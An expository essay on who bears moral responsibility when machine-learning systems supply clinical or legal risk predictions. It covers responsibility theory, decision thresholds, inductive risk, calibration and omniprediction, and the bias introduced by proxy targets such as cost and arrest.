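# Moral responsibility when machine learning supplies predictions rather than recommendations

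## Predictions, recommendations and three senses of responsibility

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or advice for a decision that the person then makes. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers use many such systems based on machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of a programmer writing it. Often the output is only a prediction, such as that a patient has a 12 per cent chance of falling seriously ill again or that a defendant has a high risk of reoffending. The doctor or judge chooses what to do about it. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility for that choice stays with the person who makes it, as it did before the software was introduced.

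### How a model produces a prediction

Most predictive systems come from supervised learning, which needs records of past cases and their outcomes. One example is a model for deciding when to discharge patients from intensive care. A patient moved to an ordinary ward too early may have to return in an emergency or may die, while one who stays too long takes a bed that someone else needs and runs a growing risk of infections and complications from treatment. *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from 50,261 stays at an American medical centre. The record of each stay contained 26 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments such as ventilation. It also contained the target variable, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. Here, that was whether the patient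 died or made an unplanned return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it, which happened after about 7 per cent of stays.

Training is a search for good internal settings. The model takes in the variables for one stay and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss compares *p* with what happened. Heo and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which is −log *p* if the event occurred and −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. An output of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of about 0.1 for a patient who came back and 2.3 for one who did not. The computer repeatedly adjusts the settings to lower the total loss, and stops when the loss on stays held back for checking no longer falls. The result is a fixed rule that turns a new patient's variables into a score. Given one patient who did badly and one who did well, the finished model scored the first higher about 80 per cent of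 the time on American stays it had not trained on, and about 76 per cent on stays from a Korean hospital.

No one in this procedure specifies what a doctor should do with the score. Every stay in the data ended in a transfer to the ward, so the score applies only to transferring the patient. It doesn't predict how the same patient would fare after two more days in intensive care.

### From prediction to action

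A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact or future event, often a probability, with no statement of what to do about it. A recommendation names an action to take. A decision is a commitment by someone with the authority to choose, and an action carries it out, as when a discharged patient goes home. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw the same four-way distinction, with "execution" as their last term. In their lending example, a model that scores a loan applicant differs, in law and in risk, from a software agent that declines the application and records the refusal. They present the scheme as their own working vocabulary, not as an established taxonomy. It is useful because one step does not always lead to the next. A lender can see a bad score and lend anyway, or overrule advice to refuse.

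In the philosophical article *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) sorts decision-support systems by what they give the user. A descriptive system gives information without recommending an action. His example is an image classifier that labels a mole "potentially cancerous". A doctor who believes the label can still remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone, depending on the patient's circumstances and what matters to the patient. Forecasts are also descriptive, and Zeiser includes risk scores for reoffending in this category.

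A prescriptive system recommends an action. Zeiser's example is a neural network for breast cancer that learned from physicians' past treatment decisions and outputs a probability for each possible therapy. These probabilities are also predictions of what other doctors would do. But because they concern the choice of treatment, a doctor can read the highest one as advice, as the network's designers proposed. Predictive and prescriptive systems may use the same technique.

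Screen design can also turn a prediction into a recommendation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex decisions, describes one interface that displayed a patient's overall risk of dying during the admission, whatever the treatment. In another, the clinician selected a treatment plan and saw the risk under that plan, with a highlight if it differed significantly from the risk under the alternatives. This second interface did not explicitly recommend a plan, but the clinician could infer a recommendation. Once everybody agrees on which outcome to minimise, a separate prediction for each option amounts to a recommendation. *Towards a decision support tool for intensive care discharge* envisages both kinds of output in a single system: a notice that a patient is ready to leave where the case is clear, and individual predictions of death and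 readmission for high-risk patients.

An imaginary hospital has bought a model that a software company, the developer, trained on past admissions, and has installed it on the general wards. Each morning the model gives the probability that each patient will deteriorate if discharged that day, where "deteriorate" means an emergency readmission or death within seven days. A clinician, the decision-maker, sees "12%" beside the name of a 78-year-old woman recovering from pneumonia. The screen shows no colour code, cut-off or advice, so the system is about as purely descriptive as any a hospital is likely to use. The clinician can keep her in, which takes up a bed and carries some risk of infection, or send her home, where she may collapse with nobody near.

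### Three senses of responsibility

The clinician can be responsible for what happens next in more than one sense, and the philosopher Gary Watson separated two of them in 1996. As Levy restates the distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, people are responsible for an action in the attributability sense if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value, and in the accountability sense if others may fairly impose sanctions on them for it. Whether sanctions are fair can depend on considerations that do not affect attributability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson thought that a person whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for moral standards may have a claim to milder blame, even if the conduct is truly that person's own.

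David Shoemaker added a third sense, answerability, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). He tied it to the judgements about reasons that lie behind an action, and attributability to character. Zeiser adapts the scheme to decision support and defines the three senses slightly differently. A decision is attributable to the person whose value judgements it reflects, the answerable person can explain and justify it, and the accountable person is a fair target of blame, sanction or praise. In most ordinary decisions, one person fills all three roles.

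The three senses of responsibility can also apply to three different people. Suppose a consultant who gives high priority to getting patients home discharges an elderly man on a Friday, writes nothing down and goes on leave. The man collapses on Saturday. The decision was the consultant's, and it expressed her priorities. The junior doctor who discussed it with her at the bedside is the only person available who can explain it to the family and defend the reasoning. The medical director can fairly be blamed for the collapse, because he had cancelled weekend follow-up visits against repeated warnings and without telling the wards. Zeiser mentions a more familiar split, in which a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision. He also points out that someone who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for negligence.

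In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, rather than one of three kinds. On her view, a person is responsible for something if it makes sense in principle to demand that they justify it, which is why nobody is responsible for their height. She treats accountability as answerability in cases where the person has broken an obligation to others.

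Much of the dispute concerns cases such as the mother of a serial killer who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker thinks her love reflects on her although she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that years of shared history do supply reasons, and that a mother who gave the child up at birth would presumably feel no such bond, but she admits she sees no way to settle the disagreement. Little of this applies to a hospital discharge, for which anyone may sensibly demand reasons. Smith's account does, however, show an ambiguity in "answerable". A clinician who cannot say where the 12 per cent came from is answerable in Smith's sense, because others can still demand a justification, but not in Zeiser's, which requires the ability to provide one.

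### Control and knowledge

Almost every account of blame includes two preconditions. The control condition requires that the person had some influence over what happened and was free to act differently. (Some lists treat causal influence and freedom as separate conditions, making three in total.) The knowledge condition concerns the person's state of mind, or what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls an epistemic property of the agent. It usually requires that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what the action might lead to. Causing a harm is therefore not enough for blame. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but may escape blame if they had no reason to expect anything of the kind.

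Ignorance is not always an excuse. Suppose the clinician skipped the training session and so never learned that the model performs badly for patients on dialysis. If one of these patients comes to harm, the clinician's ignorance seems to be her own fault. Philosophers disagree about how much fault blame requires. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that a person is to blame for an unwitting wrong only if it traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong, so a clinician who sincerely thought the session pointless would not be to blame. William FitzPatrick is less forgiving and allows blame if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. Others, including Smith, deny that blame requires control at all, provided that what the person is blamed for reflects their own evaluation of reasons.

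Computers make both conditions harder to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that designers decide in advance how an automated system will treat people they will rarely see. Its example for the knowledge condition is American judges who used reoffending scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the probabilities were calculated, partly because the method was proprietary.

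A responsibility gap arises when a harm seems to call for someone to bear responsibility, but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. This differs from the "problem of many hands", in which several people contributed to the harm and it is hard to work out who was responsible for what. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that responsibility gaps grow as people become less able to control what complex computer systems do.

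### The claim that the human remains responsible

A short argument holds that systems that only predict create no responsibility gap. The model estimates a fact, but facts alone do not settle what to do. Someone still has to weigh the risk of a collapse at home against another week on a ward. The model does not do this, so the values behind the decision must be the clinician's. The decision is therefore the clinician's own, and so is the responsibility for it. Zeiser describes this division of labour, in which the software helps form beliefs and the human supplies the aims and values, before arguing that value judgements enter descriptive systems as well.

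Even if every premise holds, the argument supports attributability more directly than answerability or accountability. Answerability also requires that the clinician can justify relying on the 12 per cent figure. Accountability requires control and knowledge. If the true figure was nearer 40 per cent and nobody could have expected the clinician to notice, the decision may be attributable to the clinician even though blame is misplaced.

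The claim is useful to developers because it marks where their part ends. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), which presents a system for diabetes risk screening, states it almost in full. Every report carries the words "for clinical reference only", and treatment decisions "remain the responsibility" of medical professionals. The developers deliberately prevent the system from issuing prescriptions or dosages, and physicians can accept or override the results of its automatic checks. The same passage warns that such tools may weaken users' independent judgement, which is hard to reconcile with leaving all the responsibility to those users.

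A hospital that adopts a predictive model can also improve its information without rewriting its rules about who signs a discharge. *2-Step Agent* (2026), which models how a person learns from a machine's forecast, notes that people sometimes see combining predictions with human choice as a way to use machine learning in high-risk settings while keeping human oversight. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats the need for human control over the final decision as a constraint on the institution, to be established before the system is designed. Where that constraint applies and the decision-maker may know things the model does not, the designer's task is to inform the decision-maker well, including about when the model is likely to do better than they would.

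Defenders of human judgement care more about what a human can take into account than about who signs the decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Zeiser lists human dignity and the preservation of human responsibility among the reasons commentators give for this right. He also cites Reuben Binns, who argues that only human judgement can do justice to the particulars of an individual case. A prediction seems to leave room for such judgement. The clinician can learn that the woman with pneumonia lives alone on the fourth floor, or that her daughter is a nurse and has taken the week off, and can decide differently in the two cases even though the prediction is 12 per cent in both.

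## From a probability to a decision

To get from 12 per cent to a decision, the clinician has to compare the mistake of keeping in a patient who would have been fine at home with the mistake of sending home a patient who then deteriorates. Once she can say how much worse one is than the other, she can work out the decision with simple arithmetic.

### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient deteriorates if discharged. Let *h* be the harm of acting needlessly, here by keeping in someone who would have been fine, and *m* the harm of failing to act, here by sending home someone who deteriorates. Keeping the patient in is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*h*. Sending the patient home is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected harm is *pm*. A clinician who wants the smaller expected harm keeps the patient in when *pm* > (1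 − *p*)*h*, which rearranges to

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *m*).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Suppose one clinician thinks a missed deterioration is nine times as bad as a needless stay. Her *m*:*h* is 9:1, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. A colleague puts the ratio at 4:1, which gives a threshold of 0.20. The woman with pneumonia, whose probability is 0.12, would stay in hospital under the first threshold and go home under the second, even though the two clinicians agree about her risk.

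Neither clinician needs a unit of harm, because doubling both *h* and *m* leaves the threshold unchanged. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued more generally in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that to choose between two actions, it is enough to know the ratios of certain differences in utility, where utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The harm *m* is one such difference, namely how much worse a patient who deteriorates fares at home than in hospital. If another day in hospital would do little for her, *m* is small and the threshold is high, no matter how bad the deterioration itself would be.

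Suppose the screen displayed "keep in" beside the patient at 0.15. That advice is right only for someone who thinks *m* is more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times *h*. "Send home" is right only for someone whose ratio is lower. The probability alone is compatible with any ratio, but whoever designs a system that recommends actions has taken a position on *m*:*h*, perhaps without noticing.

This is the best argument for separating prediction from valuation. The developer can estimate *p* without knowing what anyone on the ward values, and the clinician can set the ratio *m*:*h* without knowing how the model works. She can also change the ratio for each patient. For example, a collapse at home is worse for someone who lives alone, so *m* is larger and the threshold is lower.

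The separation also has a political attraction. Dressel, in *Inductive risk* (2022), describes the worry that scientists who build their own moral or political values into their results constrain other people's choices. On this account, the constraint is illegitimate if it removes options those people might want and they never consented to it. A hospice and a surgical ward may reasonably weigh a needless night in hospital differently. If the developer supplies only *p*, both can use the same model.

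### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting hypotheses

Philosophers of science were arguing about this separation decades before hospitals had predictive models. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) claimed that moral judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner did not rely on the familiar point that values guide the choice of research problems, because opponents could answer that this choice comes before the science starts.

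Rudner's example was a drug with a toxic ingredient. We would demand far more evidence before accepting that the dose is too small to kill than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how probable the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed it to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in that form. Later writers called the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

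The same reasoning applies here as in the discharge decision. The action is accepting that the drug is safe, *h* is the harm of accepting this if it is false, and *m* is the harm of not accepting it if it is true. If *h* is 99 times *m*, the hypothesis should be accepted only if its probability is above 0.99. For the belt buckles, the ratio might be 3:1, which would lower the threshold to 0.75. Dressel derives a threshold of this form for scientific choices in general, including whether to use a particular model.

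Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must weigh the consequences of error, but he concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus, which doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. A physician about to inoculate a child needs to be surer than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so a laboratory that accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly. If it adopts the stricter standard, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both of them the same probability and let each apply their own utilities, or make a separate decision for each use. The second option amounts to writing a recommendation for every customer. He thought it meaningless even to speak of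 how bad it would be to accept a general scientific law wrongly, because such a law bears on countless different choices.

The hospital's model reports a probability. The 9:1 clinician and the 4:1 clinician can both use its 0.15, but a "high risk" label could not suit both, because the first would want the cut-off at 0.10 and the second at 0.20. Jeffrey's defence therefore covers fewer systems than the term "descriptive" does. Zeiser's mole classifier, for example, recommends nothing, but it applies a cut-off that someone chose.

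Rudner anticipated the reply that the scientist only determines the probability *p* of the hypothesis. He argued that determining this is just accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. He wrote that these difficulties might be fatal to his view but could not justify the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

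The philosopher Heather Douglas has since objected that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress. If the scientist does not accept that the probability is *p*, it seems she must assign a probability to that claim, then another to the new claim, and so on without end. Defenders of Jeffrey reply that in practice the chain is short. In an experiment on whether a chemical gives rats cancer, the result depends on statistical approximations, which depend on how reliably pathologists tell diseased tissue from healthy tissue. Researchers can put upper and lower bounds on the pathologists' errors and stop there, without accepting anything further.

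That may describe a laboratory fairly, but in a hospital somebody decided that the model's figures were good enough to put on a screen, and a clinician who compares "12%" with her threshold is relying on the figure. Both are accepting something in Rudner's sense, so the stakes affect how thoroughly the developer and the hospital ought to test the model. Rudner's rejoinder shows that values help to decide which probabilities are fit for use, but how bad a missed deterioration is compared with a needless stay (*m*:*h*) is a separate judgement, which is still left to the clinician.

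### Believing a claim and acting on it

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both positions in *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984, first published in 1960). He argued against Jeffrey that scientists do accept hypotheses, and against Rudner that they can do so without consulting their moral or practical preferences. Rudner's argument works only if accepting a hypothesis commits a person to acting on it. Levi's *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* calls this the "behavioral" sense of acceptance, in which accepting a claim means acting on it in pursuit of some objective. A person can also accept a claim in an ordinary sense, with no practical objective in mind.

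On this view, the standard for belief can come from the rules of scientific inference. As Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi accepted that committing to these rules may involve a value judgement, but claimed that a scientist who has committed to them needs no further value judgements to apply them. Levi left open whether the rules would lead every investigator to the same standard of evidence.

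Audi uses Rudner's drug example to show that a person's willingness to act on a belief can vary with the stakes while the belief stays the same. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, but think the evidence is only just sufficient and refuse to support giving it to the public. The same scientist might take the drug if forced to choose in a life-or-death emergency.

More recently, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) have defended value-freedom in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, arguing that the argument from inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar fact that scientists can be wrong. In their view, fallibility alone does not show that social values must set the standard of evidence, and letting them do so would make scientific disagreements harder to resolve. They allow that a narrower version of the argument may have some force in scientific advice on policy, where errors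 have foreseeable practical consequences and withholding judgement is undesirable.

Hospital discharge looks much more like policy advice than pure research. The patient will either stay tonight or leave, so the clinician cannot suspend judgement as a physicist can. The developer also knows that people will act on the output, because the hospital bought it for that purpose. Levi's distinction gives a good reason why a researcher may believe something without deciding what to do about it, but it is a much weaker defence for a developer who puts a label on a clinical screen. A developer who displays only a probability does not need the distinction, because the clinician still decides both what to believe and what to do.

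Dressel gives a more limited defence. He argues that an ideal scientist, who knows all the available evidence and puts the advancement of science before everything else, could make choices of method without moral or political values, so such values are not strictly unavoidable. But he thinks the ideal scientist should use them when two options are equally good for science, because doing some good without setting science back is better than choosing at random. Near-ties may be common, especially in young fields and where the evidence supports only a range such as 0.3 to 0.4.

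Developers are likely to face such ties. Suppose two versions of the discharge model do equally well in tests, but one tends to overestimate frail patients' risk and the other to underestimate it. By Dressel's reasoning, the developer should ask which error would do more harm on a ward. The developer, who was supposed to supply only *p*, would then also have to consider *m*:*h*.

*A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues against giving individual scientists this kind of task, because they would have to frame social decisions and assess the full range of their consequences. The objection has some force here, since the software company would need to know how short of beds each hospital is and how soon a district nurse can visit to weigh the consequences properly. But in a tie the company still has to choose one version, and its choice will have consequences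 even if it tosses a coin.

### The price of hedging

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is a form of hedging, since a scientist who reports a 0.9 probability that the vaccine is safe claims less than one who reports that it is safe. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that hedging does not avoid inductive risk. Anyone who makes a report wants it to be both informative and free of error, but saying more with fewer qualifications makes error more likely. A probability is also a claim that may be wrong, and the analyst still chooses how cautious to be in reaching it, how many sources of error to consider, and how precisely to state it.

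For the woman with pneumonia, the developer could report a probability of 12 per cent, 8 to 16 per cent, or 2 to 40 per cent. The last range is the safest claim but gives the clinician almost no information. The range of 8 to 16 per cent is enough for the 4:1 clinician, who sends the patient home because her threshold of 20 per cent lies above it. It doesn't help her 9:1 colleague, whose threshold of 10 per cent lies inside it. How much precision to risk depends on the practical consequences of giving the clinician a wrong figure and of giving her no usable figure.

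Hicks and colleagues also object to the arithmetic of decision theory because it puts outcomes as different as human health, economic productivity and intact ecosystems on a single scale. The same problem affects *h*, which combines this patient's risk of infection with another patient's wait for the bed. A clinician may doubt that any one number captures both. But whoever sets the threshold would face this difficulty with or without a model.

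The argument about hedging shows that a probability involves value judgements, but it does not refute the claim that a probability leaves the final weighing open. A developer who reports 12 per cent instead of a range has taken a risk on the clinician's behalf. The clinician still has to decide how many needless stays are acceptable to prevent one collapse.

### One predictor for many decisions

Jeffrey's division of labour also requires good probabilities. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that calibration is what makes probabilities useful for decisions. In the most common sense, a model is calibrated if the event happens in a share *p* of the cases to which the model gives probability *p*.

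If 100 patients each have a score of 0.15 and the model is calibrated, 15 of them would deteriorate at home and 85 would not. Counting a needless stay as one unit of harm, keeping everybody in does 85 units. Sending everybody home does 15 × 9 = 135 units by the 9:1 clinician's weighting and 15 × 4 = 60 by the 4:1 clinician's. Each clinician therefore does less harm by her own standards if she follows her threshold, and she can work out the total without knowing which patients will deteriorate. If the model is miscalibrated and 25 of the 100 would deteriorate, the 4:1 clinician still sends them all home, which does 25 × 4 = 100 units of harm when keeping them in would have done 75.

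Höltgen uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of one unit and being without one in the rain is a loss of three, so the threshold for carrying one is a 0.25 probability of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower total loss over the whole run of days. Someone who minds the rain less can use the same forecasts with a higher threshold. The rule assumes that people want to minimize their total loss. A person who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would carry an umbrella whenever the forecast was above zero, and a clinician with the same attitude would discharge almost no patients.

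Calibration on its own is a weak requirement. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be calibrated but nearly useless. Höltgen points out that forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning they separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. Past calibration is good evidence of future calibration only if the patients used for testing resemble future patients. When they do, a reasonably large test is likely to reveal a large error. For example, if a model underestimated risk by an average of 0.2 across a whole population, fewer than 0.4 per cent of possible samples of 500 would show an average error under 0.05.

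A more serious limitation appears when the harms vary from patient to patient. Suppose that half of the 100 patients at 0.15 live alone and half live with their families. The clinician sets *m*:*h* at 8:1 for the first group, giving a threshold of 0.11, and at 4:1 for the second, giving 0.20. She therefore keeps in everyone who lives alone and sends everyone else home. But perhaps those who still live alone are sturdier, with a true risk of 0.08, and those with their families are frailer, with a true risk of 0.22. The average is still 0.15, so the model is calibrated at that score, but she has made the wrong decision for both groups. In Höltgen's terms, the predictions must be calibrated separately on each set of cases with the same stakes.

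Computer scientists have tried to guarantee that one predictor will serve many users. Gopalan, Kalai, Reingold, Sharan and Wieder introduced the idea in *Omnipredictors* (2022). It starts with a collection of loss functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of action and outcome. For the discharge decision, the loss is *h* for a needless stay, *m* for a missed deterioration and zero otherwise. There is also a class *C* of rival rules, which go straight from a patient's record *x* to an action. A predictor *p* is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function ℓ in the collection,

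average of ℓ(*y*, *k*(*p*(*x*))) ≤ lowest average of ℓ(*y*, *c*(*x*)) for any rule *c* in *C*, plus a small error ε.

Here *y* is the outcome, and *k* maps a probability to the action with the least expected loss. For the clinician, *k* compares the probability with *h*/(*h* + *m*). Under the guarantee, she can choose or change her ratio after the company has trained the model, without any retraining, and still do about as well, on average, as if the company had known the ratio and picked the best rule in *C* for it.

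The method relies on multicalibration, a stronger form of calibration. Roughly, the predictions must be calibrated within every group that the rules in *C* can tell apart. A rival rule could beat the clinician's threshold only by picking out patients whose risk differs from their score, such as the frail patients living with their families. If *C* includes rules that use living arrangements, multicalibration requires correcting that error.

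The guarantee holds only if all the users care about the same outcome and the patients come from the same population as the data. A clinician who worries mainly about pain, for example, gets no assurance from a model of readmission and death. The guarantee also covers only comparisons with rules in *C*, so a better rule may exist outside *C*. The basic version further assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome, so it doesn't cover a clinician who considers a collapse worse for a patient who lives alone.

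A related idea is decision calibration, which Zhao, Kim, Sahoo, Ma and Ermon proposed in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). It requires that, for a specified set of decision-makers who each choose the action with the lowest predicted loss, the average loss they expect matches the average loss they suffer. This is useful when a model distinguishes many possible outcomes, such as a long list of diagnoses, because full calibration would then need an impractical amount of data. Höltgen notes that this approach, too, is restricted to losses that depend only on the prediction and the outcome. A model that gave everyone the average risk would also meet the requirement, because decision-makers would still expect the correct total harm. Omniprediction also requires the resulting decisions to compare well with those of the rival rules.

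### Prediction and judgement in economics

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make the same distinction for a different purpose. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), they treat advances in artificial intelligence as improvements in prediction, and use "judgment" for the process of working out what each action would be worth in each situation, which takes time and thought. Their model implies that better prediction makes judgment more valuable, as long as judging is not too difficult.

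In the discharge decision, for example, the two clinicians without a model might know only that about 7 per cent of patients deteriorate. That is below both of their thresholds, so they would send the same people home despite disagreeing about *m*:*h*. Once a model gives patients different risks, from 1 to 40 per cent, the decision for everyone between 10 and 20 per cent depends on the ratio, so the clinicians have a reason to think hard about it.

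But once someone has written a judgement down, no person needs to apply it. If the hospital adopts 9:1 as its policy, software can compare every score with 0.10 and display "keep in" or "send home". Prediction and judgement are separate tasks, but it doesn't follow that a human must do the judging, or that this human must be the clinician at the bedside.

If the separation between prediction and decision holds, a hospital *can* leave the decision to the clinician, who will then weigh the harm of a collapse against that of a needless stay. But the formula takes *p* as given, and *p* depends on what counts as deterioration. Someone at the software company decided that long before the clinician saw the figure of 12 per cent.

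## Choosing what to measure and predict

No hospital database has a column for "deterioration", so the software company trained its model to predict emergency readmission or death within seven days of discharge. It could instead have counted only deaths, extended the window to thirty days, or telephoned patients after a week to ask how they were coping. Each option suits some patients better than others. A thirty-day window includes more of the slow declines typical of frail people, but also many events that one more night in hospital would not have prevented. Counting only deaths would record a discharge as a success even if the patient had a terrifying ambulance journey back to hospital and survived.

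Readmission also depends on the patient coming back. Someone who lives an hour from the nearest emergency department may become as ill as a readmitted patient but recover slowly at home, and the illness will not appear in the database. A model trained on this data gives such people low risk scores, so clinicians who rely on it will send more of them home too early.

### Turning an idea into a column of data

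A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing someone cares about. Social scientists have long had to assess their proxies, because no instrument measures poverty or intelligence directly. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied social scientists' methods to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They call an unobservable idea such as health need a construct, and point out that any way of measuring a construct relies on assumptions about how it shows up in data. Construct validity is the extent to which a number measures what its users think it measures.

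Jacobs and Wallach's tests for construct validity include several that the discharge model could fail. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole idea, and readmission and death leave out pain and lost independence. Convergent validity concerns whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, such as district nurses' notes. Discriminant validity is poor if the measure also picks up something irrelevant, such as distance from the hospital. They also include consequential validity, which concerns what happens to people once an organisation starts using the measure.

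Developers often begin with the data they have. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas observed a corporate data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). The team worked on car finance for people with poor credit. It wanted to identify good prospects for dealers but ended up predicting credit scores, for which it could get data. Passi and Barocas found that the definition of the problem kept changing during such work, and that people rarely discussed the changes in moral terms. The company behind the discharge model may also have chosen readmissions because hospitals already count them.

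### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from American programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one commercial model.

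The hospital the researchers studied automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent background information to their doctors and asked them to consider enrolment. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, counting the chronic illnesses of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

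The researchers simulated a correction to find out how many places this gap affected. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The disparity came from the model's target variable, which was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The model's cost forecasts were well calibrated for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients' costs averaged $35,541 and White patients' $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers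 looked to other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the causes, a perfect forecast of cost would still have understated how ill Black patients were.

Cost was a defensible choice. Sick people generally cost more, one aim of the programme was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used models. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

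| Target variable | Black patients in the top group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The first model works best for an insurer that wants to manage its most expensive patients, while the third works best for a patient who is very ill but has cost little. All three models predicted reasonably well, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of model could nearly double or halve the number of Black patients in the top group.

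None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but a patient with five well-managed conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than one with two neglected conditions. A model that predicts benefit would need evidence on how similar patients fare with and without the programme, which is harder to obtain than billing data.

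The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

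### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Criminal courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their records mostly show whether the police arrested the defendant again. An arrest depends on what the person did and on how many officers were nearby. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle which found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

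Suppose that in each of two districts, half of a group commits one offence a year and the other half commits two. The police make an arrest for one offence in two in the first district and one in ten in the second. Among people with exactly one arrest last year, those in the first district are evenly divided between the two types, so they average 1.5 offences a year. Those in the second average about 1.64, because a single arrest there is a stronger sign of frequent offending. If nobody's habits change, the people in the first district can expect 0.75 arrests next year and those in the second about 0.16. A model that learns to predict arrests will therefore give much higher scores to the people in the first district, even though they offend slightly less.

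Adding the district to the model's inputs improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general condition for this. Roughly, developers should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome, or the other way round. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice to include more data still holds.

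The researchers tested this on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's health data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. The model with fewer inputs identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

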